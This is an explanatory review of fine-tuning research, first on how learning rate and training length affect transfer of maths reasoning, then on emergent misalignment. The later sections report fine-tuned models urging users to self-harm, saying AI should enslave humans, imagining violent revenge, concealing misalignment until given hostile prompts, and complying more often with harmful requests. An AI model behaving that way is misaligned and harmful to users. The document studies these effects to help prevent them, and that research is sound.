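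The second pass raised the MMLU-Pro score to the level the higher rate reached in one pass, and raised the programming score to just above its starting point. It did not improve GPQA-Diamond and barely improved instruction following or helpfulness. Even after two passes, the model had had less opportunity to learn than at the higher rate, because two passes at 0.00001 allow its weights about two-fifths as much movement as one pass at 0.00005. Its maths scores were also still slightly lower.

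### Worse before better

Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps, at a peak rate of 0.00005. Most scores dipped sharply near the start, recovered, and ended above their original level. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Test | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.2 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
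| LiveCodeBench | 15.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.3 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.8 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| IFEval | 35.6 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| HaluEval | 50.2 | 74.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.8 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 96.0 |

Answer length helps explain the dip. On MMLU-Pro, the average answer grew from about 900 tokens before training to 27,300 at step 20, then shrank to 4,100 by the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers at step 20 probably hit it before reaching a conclusion. The model seems to have learned to produce long reasoning before it learned to use it. In one geometry problem at step 40, it derived an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. By step 640, it could find and correct its own arithmetic error on the same problem.

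This helps explain the one-pass result at the lower rate. On seven of the eight tests, the one-pass scores fall between the longer run's scores at steps 20 and 40, which suggests the model was still recovering from the dip.

The figures also allow a comparison at equal maths ability, which Ren and colleagues don't make. After two passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model scored within 1 point of the longer run at step 40 on both maths tests. It was also within 1 point on programming, science and MMLU-Pro. For these subjects, transfer depended on how much maths reasoning the model had learned, and the learning rate made no visible difference beyond that.

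The general tests fit this pattern less well. At the same maths ability, the lower-rate model was 4 points worse at following instructions, 6 points worse on HaluEval and 14 points worse on helpfulness. The last two gaps are several times the standard deviation between seeds in the longer run, so the learning rate may have had an effect of its own. But this compares one run with an average of three, and the schedules were different. At step 40 the longer run's learning rate was still warming up, at about 0.00003.

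### What else limits transfer

Taking more steps isn't enough to complete the training. Ren and colleagues compared two runs with the same batch size and 640 steps each. One trained on about 2,500 examples eight times, and the other trained on all 20,480 once. The run that repeated examples scored 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME and 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Eight passes through the full set with a larger batch scored higher still.

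Training too aggressively can also hurt performance. Ren and colleagues doubled the training to 16 passes and tried more aggressive learning-rate schedules. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and decay, scores held steady or kept improving. At the same rate without decay, scores on some tests outside mathematics fell late in training. At 0.0001 without decay, performance fell broadly, including in mathematics, and the answers began to get longer again.

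The training data made a bigger difference than any of the learning rates in the first table. These are the final scores (%) of the same model trained on four datasets with the same settings:

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
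| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it raised the model's MATH500 score by nearly 14 points and its programming score by 6. Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedures in the reasoning transfer, such as checking a result and going back to try something else. Training on the human-written solutions lowered the model's scores on all four tests. However, Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for all four datasets. If the human solutions contained more tokens that the model found improbable, Lin and colleagues' theory suggests that they needed a lower rate, so the learning rate could have caused some of the decline.

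Transfer also depended on model size. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same maths data, and the larger ones generally gained more. The smallest finished slightly below its starting scores on MATH500 (from 58.9% to 56.2%) and programming (from 9.1% to 7.0%), although it gained nearly 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Its programming answers still averaged about 29,000 tokens at the end of training. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that weak models copy the look of reasoning without learning to reason. Another possible explanation is that the small model needed a different learning rate. More training might also have helped, but its scores had barely changed over the last 320 steps.

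Some earlier abilities got worse even as transfer improved. After eight passes on the long-reasoning data, the 14-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than before, but the share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning raised that share only to 23.3%.

### Matching the new skill directly

In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared learning rates at roughly equal skill. Like SDFT, on-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, but the teacher is a separate, stronger model. Their version takes less compute because it stops each answer early, here after 1,024 tokens, and trains only on that part. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base.

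They picked checkpoints with similar scores on AIME 2024, then tested them on other subjects:

| Learning rate | Steps | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 5.2 | 26.5 | 17.6 |
| 0.00005 | 10 | 26.3 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 25.0 | 49.3 | 26.6 |
| 0.000005 | 50 | 25.2 | 47.8 | 26.6 |

The highest of these learning rates did not harm performance outside mathematics, and the model trained with it scored 7 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the one trained with the lowest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reducing the rate doesn't significantly improve generalisation with their method.

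This result covers only one student, one teacher and one answer length, with no repeated seeds. AIME has only 30 questions, so similar scores are a rough guide to similar skill. Zhang and colleagues left out a rate of 0.0002 because it damaged the model's performance too badly to compare. The finding therefore applies only below some limit between 0.00005 and 0.0002.

It's also unclear how much of the gain is transfer. Ren and colleagues tested the same student before training and it scored 55.2% on MMLU-Pro, more than twice the score Zhang and colleagues reported. They used different prompts, a different sample of questions and less randomness in sampling answers. Training may largely have taught the student to give its answers in a usable form, which would raise its score in every subject without any new reasoning ability. If so, the higher learning rate may have led by 7 points because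 it taught this faster.

Zhang and colleagues' method may also tolerate a larger learning rate than ordinary SFT, since the student trains on text it generates itself. When they instead trained the student to imitate the openings of another model's answers, a large learning rate quickly damaged its maths performance, and a smaller one only slowed the decline.

### Robots and unfamiliar tasks

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that learning rates at both the low and high ends of the range did harm. They trained and tested π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, in simulation. In one of their methods, filtered supervised fine-tuning, they had the robot attempt each training task 20 times, trained the model on the successful attempts, and repeated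 this for ten rounds.

Korniak and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0000025, 0.000025 and 0.00025 on four sets of tasks, with three seeds each. Two sets contained a single task, and the other two contained 8 and 16. The lowest rate hurt performance on the training tasks, and the highest hurt performance on held-out tasks, so they chose the middle rate as the best compromise.

The other settings stayed the same, so the lowest rate had a hundredth of the highest rate's total step length. Incomplete training is the obvious explanation for its poor results. The method could make the problem worse from one round to the next, because a robot that succeeds 30% of the time produces about 6 useful examples in 20 attempts, while one that has improved to 60% produces about 12.

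Incomplete training is a much less likely explanation for the harm at the highest rate, but the cause may be forgetting rather than a failure of transfer. On one of the two benchmarks, the original model already succeeded on about 30% of tasks, including those with unseen objects, so a lower held-out score could mean that the model had forgotten how to handle those objects. Elsewhere in the study, fine-tuning on a single task reduced success on unseen objects to below the original model's level.

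Limiting which weights could change produced a similar trade-off. Training the whole model, rather than only the part that generates movements, raised success by more than 12 points on the training tasks and in unseen scenes. But it cut success on unseen objects by 10.6 points from the original level, compared with 2.2 points when only the movement part was trained. The choice of training method mattered more. With enough varied training tasks, a reinforcement-learning method that learned to estimate the value of each movement gained up to 39 points on unseen objects.

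### Learning rate or incomplete training?

Ren and colleagues' one-pass comparison and the robot sweep both held the length of training fixed, so a lower rate meant less learning. Lower rates had no advantage when Zhang and colleagues held the new skill roughly fixed, or in Ren and colleagues' results at equal maths ability. Most of the poor transfer at low rates therefore seems to come from incomplete training. The worse general behaviour that remained at equal maths ability is the result most likely to reflect a real disadvantage of low rates, though it comes from a single run.

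The harm at high rates is more likely to come from the learning rate itself, but these runs weren't matched either. The high-rate robot models may have trained for too long. Testing them when they first equalled the middle-rate models on the training tasks would show whether stopping earlier could have preserved their performance on the other tasks.

In a similar test for language models, models would be trained at several learning rates until they all reached the same maths score, with several seeds and the learning rate fully decayed at the end of every run. Training would have to continue well past the dip. Matching the total step length of Ren and colleagues' eight passes at 0.00005 would take about 40 passes at 0.00001, and repeating the same problems that often could make memorisation another difference between the runs.

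## Does the learning rate affect whether narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly?

A lower learning rate usually reduces unwanted changes in behaviour outside the fine-tuning data, but apparently only because the model fits that data less closely. Among runs that reach the same training loss, researchers have found that the learning rate has little effect on these changes, while the choice of optimiser has a large effect.

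Wide generalisation is welcome when a model learns to reason from maths problems, but can be dangerous when the training examples are harmful. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models trained this way encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and the experts they surveyed before publishing had not expected it.

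### How LoRA limits the update

Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

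The rank also limits how many independent changes the update can make. One can write the product as a sum with at most 32 terms:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v is in the layer's input and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the layer's output. The singular value σ sets the term's strength. If one σ is much larger than the rest, nearly all of the update lies along a single pair of directions.

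Training a single pair of vectors can be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. Turner and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a raised learning rate and scaling factor. Depending on the harmful dataset, the model gave misaligned answers to between 9.5% and 21.5% of unrelated questions. Full fine-tuning of the same model produced up to 36%, so LoRA isn't the cause.

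### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when misalignment appears during training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code. They trained the open models with rank-32 LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples, which took 43 steps. They saved about eight checkpoints from each run.

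The test for misalignment had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly lower than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They needed this comparison because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The loss of safety also depends on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of harmful answers by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully.

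Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For each affected run, the table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and how much of the final insecure-coding skill the model had by then:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93.3% | Step 8, 100% |
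| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 96.6% | Step 12, 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not misaligned | Step 28, 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not misaligned | Step 32, 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Not misaligned | Step 36, 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before they became misaligned. A model can reach that level early in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the skill by step 8, and most of its run came afterwards.

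A checkpoint without significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two of the early-stopped models with hostile instructions, such as telling the model to be evil. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, closer to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% than to the secure-code copy's 21% to 27%. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code copy when told to be evil. So stopping early may prevent misalignment in some models and only hide it in others.

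OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give users intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate instead. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

If the number of steps was unchanged, the total step length was only 3% of the default. Since the model still learned almost the whole task, the default rate must have moved it much further than the task required. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only this one reduced rate, so we don't know how misalignment changes between 0.03 and 1 times the default.

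### When the task itself is close to the harm

Stopping early worked much less well when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. At the last safe checkpoint, training loss had fallen by an average of only 38.6% of its eventual total drop, and no model reached 90% of that drop before becoming misaligned.

This is partly because the test overlaps with the training data. Some of the test sentences are about human safety, so a model that has learned to give patients dangerous advice is likely to do badly on them even if it hasn't generalised very far.

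The 38.6% also isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on code by the skill learned and progress on medicine by the fall in training loss. A model can master a skill before its loss stops falling, so measuring both tasks by loss might narrow the difference.

Truthfulness is further from the medical training task. Seven of the 12 models got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Among the six with a safe checkpoint, the last safe checkpoint came on average after 88.1% of the fall in loss. In four of the six, at least 90% of the fall came before truthfulness declined.

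In two of the runs on insecure code, however, truthfulness declined before the model had learned even 6% of the coding skill, so early stopping can't help in those runs. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a lower learning rate might help by letting the model find a narrower solution, but they didn't test this. That benefit would differ from the one seen in GPT-4o, because the lower rate would have to change what the model learns and not just how much.

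### A sevenfold difference between optimisers

*Evil Spectra* (June 2026) tests more of the training settings. Jason (who gives only a first name in a post on the forum LessWrong), Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimisers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes, for a total of 128 combinations.

The misalignment rate differed sevenfold between optimisers. Muon preserved alignment best, and Lion, which moves each weight according to the sign of a momentum-averaged gradient, did worst. Runs that reached a lower training loss were generally more misaligned, but even at the same loss, the optimisers produced substantially different amounts of misalignment.

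Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, seemed to affect alignment only through the final training loss. But Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates caused more forgetting of general abilities at the same loss. Misalignment may therefore depend less than forgetting does on how training reaches a given loss, though the two studies used different models and data.

Jason's team tried to explain the optimiser effect using the singular values of the LoRA update. If an update has four directions with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction accounts for 97% of the update's squared size, compared with 25% if all four were equal. Adam and Lion produced concentrated updates of this kind, while Muon spread the update almost evenly across directions, as its design would suggest.

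Concentration might make misalignment broader, but it doesn't guarantee this. When one term dominates, the update pushes the layer's output along u₁ whenever the input contains some of v₁. If u₁ makes answers more harmful and v₁ is present in most questions, the harm will spread to most topics. But the effect could be narrow if v₁ appeared only in medical questions.

To test whether concentration was a cause, Jason's team added a penalty that encouraged more equal singular values. With Adam and Lion, the penalty restored much of the lost alignment while barely raising training loss. When Adam was used to fine-tune on insecure code, it removed emergent misalignment completely. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of the optimisers, because the penalty changed how the update was spread without changing the optimiser.

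The explanation is incomplete, however. Lion with the penalty was still much more misaligned than Muon. Plain SGD had the most concentrated updates, yet its models were more aligned than the others, and the penalty made them less aligned. The SGD runs ended with much higher losses, so their better alignment may partly reflect how little they had learned. Jason notes that plain SGD was the only optimiser tested without anything like momentum, which could also have affected its models' alignment.

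All these runs used supervised fine-tuning on answers that the models hadn't written themselves. It is not yet known whether the optimiser matters as much in reinforcement learning, which can also cause emergent misalignment.

### Do the two studies disagree about learning rate?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that a much lower learning rate removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment. Jason's team found that the learning rate matters only through its effect on the final loss. These results are compatible because training at a lower rate for a fixed number of steps normally leaves a higher loss.

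It may seem odd that GPT-4o could have a higher loss and still keep 97.7% of its task performance. But a task score can level off long before the loss does. Suppose a model writes the insecure version of a program with probability p, so that its loss is −log p:

| Probability of insecure code | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 |

The model in the first row has over 95% of the second model's task performance, but its loss is ten times as high. Either early stopping or a lower learning rate could produce a model like the first, which performs the task well but hasn't fitted the data as closely as it could.

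One could test whether the lower learning rate prevents misalignment by training GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate for about 33 times as many steps. If misalignment returned once the loss matched that of the default run, the lower rate would only have delayed it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the closest existing evidence. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, at learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. Let p be the unsafe rate in the training domain and q the rate in another. Across models and settings, the results lay close to a line

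Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as the logit does when calculating effective robustness. The line accounted for 97% of the variation for medicine and do-it-yourself repairs.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the line predicts:

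| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Unsafe answers in the other domain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 61% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% |

On such a line, a lower learning rate can reduce harm in the other domain only by making the model learn less in the training domain.

The choice of layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. So once a model had learned the unsafe medical behaviour well, less of it spread to other topics if they had trained only the late layers. But sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

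Mukherjee and colleagues' learning-rate result has some limits. They used AdamW for every run, so they couldn't show the differences between optimisers that Jason's team found. They also left out any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were nonsense, which probably excluded some of the highest learning rates. The line was less accurate for models they hadn't used to fit it, typically explaining about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe behaviour.

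### Can a different schedule avoid the problem?

If several solutions fit the harmful data equally well, a different learning-rate schedule might lead training to a less harmful one. To look for such a solution, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it partway, or repeatedly raised and lowered it.

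They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in alignment score would suggest that the better run's schedule had found a better solution. On questions about harmful topics, the largest difference was 14.4 points out of 100 when they tested only 24 questions but 1.5 points when they tested all 320, so the apparent improvement was mostly due to the small number of questions.

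Training loss still predicted alignment well on those 320 questions, with a correlation of 0.84. On 200 everyday questions the correlation was about 0.5, so other factors accounted for much of the variation there. Across several models and datasets, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment.

This is only weak evidence that no schedule can help. The schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate produced very similar loss curves when their learning rates were the same, and the smoother schedules also converged by the end. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have found the same solution. They tested the schedules on only one model and one harmful dataset.

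### Does model size matter?

The two main studies disagree about the effect of model size on misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on medical advice. With insecure code, the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. Jason's team compared 12 models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters and found roughly the same misalignment rate in all those above 1 billion. Turner and colleagues found a weak upward trend with size between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

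The range of model sizes tested could explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, including GPT-4o, whose size they had to estimate. Their largest open model had 671 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the largest model Jason's team tested.

The studies also measured different things. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much worse a model was than its secure-code copy, while Jason's team reported the misalignment rate. If two models each give 20% misaligned answers after harmful training, but their secure-code copies give 1% and 15%, the gaps are 19 and 5 points. Jason adds that flaws in the standard way of measuring emergent misalignment might explain the lack of a size effect.

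The training data matter too. Turner and colleagues report that fine-tuning on insecure code made the coding version of Qwen-32B give misaligned answers 6% of the time but did not misalign the ordinary version. Fine-tuning the ordinary version on harmful medical, financial or extreme sports advice raised its rate to between 18% and 39%. A study that relies on insecure code could therefore conclude that smaller models are resistant when a different dataset would misalign them. But Schreiber and Goldstein also found a size effect with medical advice, so the dataset can't be the only explanation.

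Differences in answer length can make the results of these experiments misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths. When the lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

Differences in training loss could also explain the size effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every open model for the same number of steps, with a learning rate chosen for each model. The larger models may have fitted the harmful data more closely in those steps, which would make them more misaligned even if size had no effect of its own. A larger model may start with a lower loss, so comparing models at the same loss would be difficult. Comparing them at the same level of harmful behaviour in the training domain would be a reasonable substitute.

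### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn this narrow solution but normally don't. To obtain it, the researchers had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from a reference.

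They then compared the narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes harmful across many topics. The general solution had a lower loss, was less sensitive to disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. One plausible reason for the lower loss is that a general solution has to represent only the harmful behaviour, whereas a narrow solution also has to represent the condition that the question is about medicine.

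Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' schedules may not have avoided misalignment because the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one. If so, changing the speed of training wouldn't make the model more likely to learn the narrow solution.

It also suggests that gradient noise could make broad misalignment more likely, though Soligo and colleagues didn't test this. Noise disturbs the weights at every step, so training should be less likely to stay at a sensitive solution than at a stable one. At the same training loss, runs with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size would then be more broadly misaligned. Noise would favour the harmful solution here for the same reason it might favour a robust one in a network trained from scratch.

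Jason's team found that learning rate and batch size didn't seem to matter once they accounted for the final loss, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. The general solution's lower loss may be enough for training to move towards it at any noise level, or gradient noise may be weak in the directions that separate the two solutions. A direct test would start from the narrow solution, remove the KL penalty and continue training with different batch sizes at the same learning rate. If noise matters, the models trained with smaller batches should become broadly misaligned in fewer steps.
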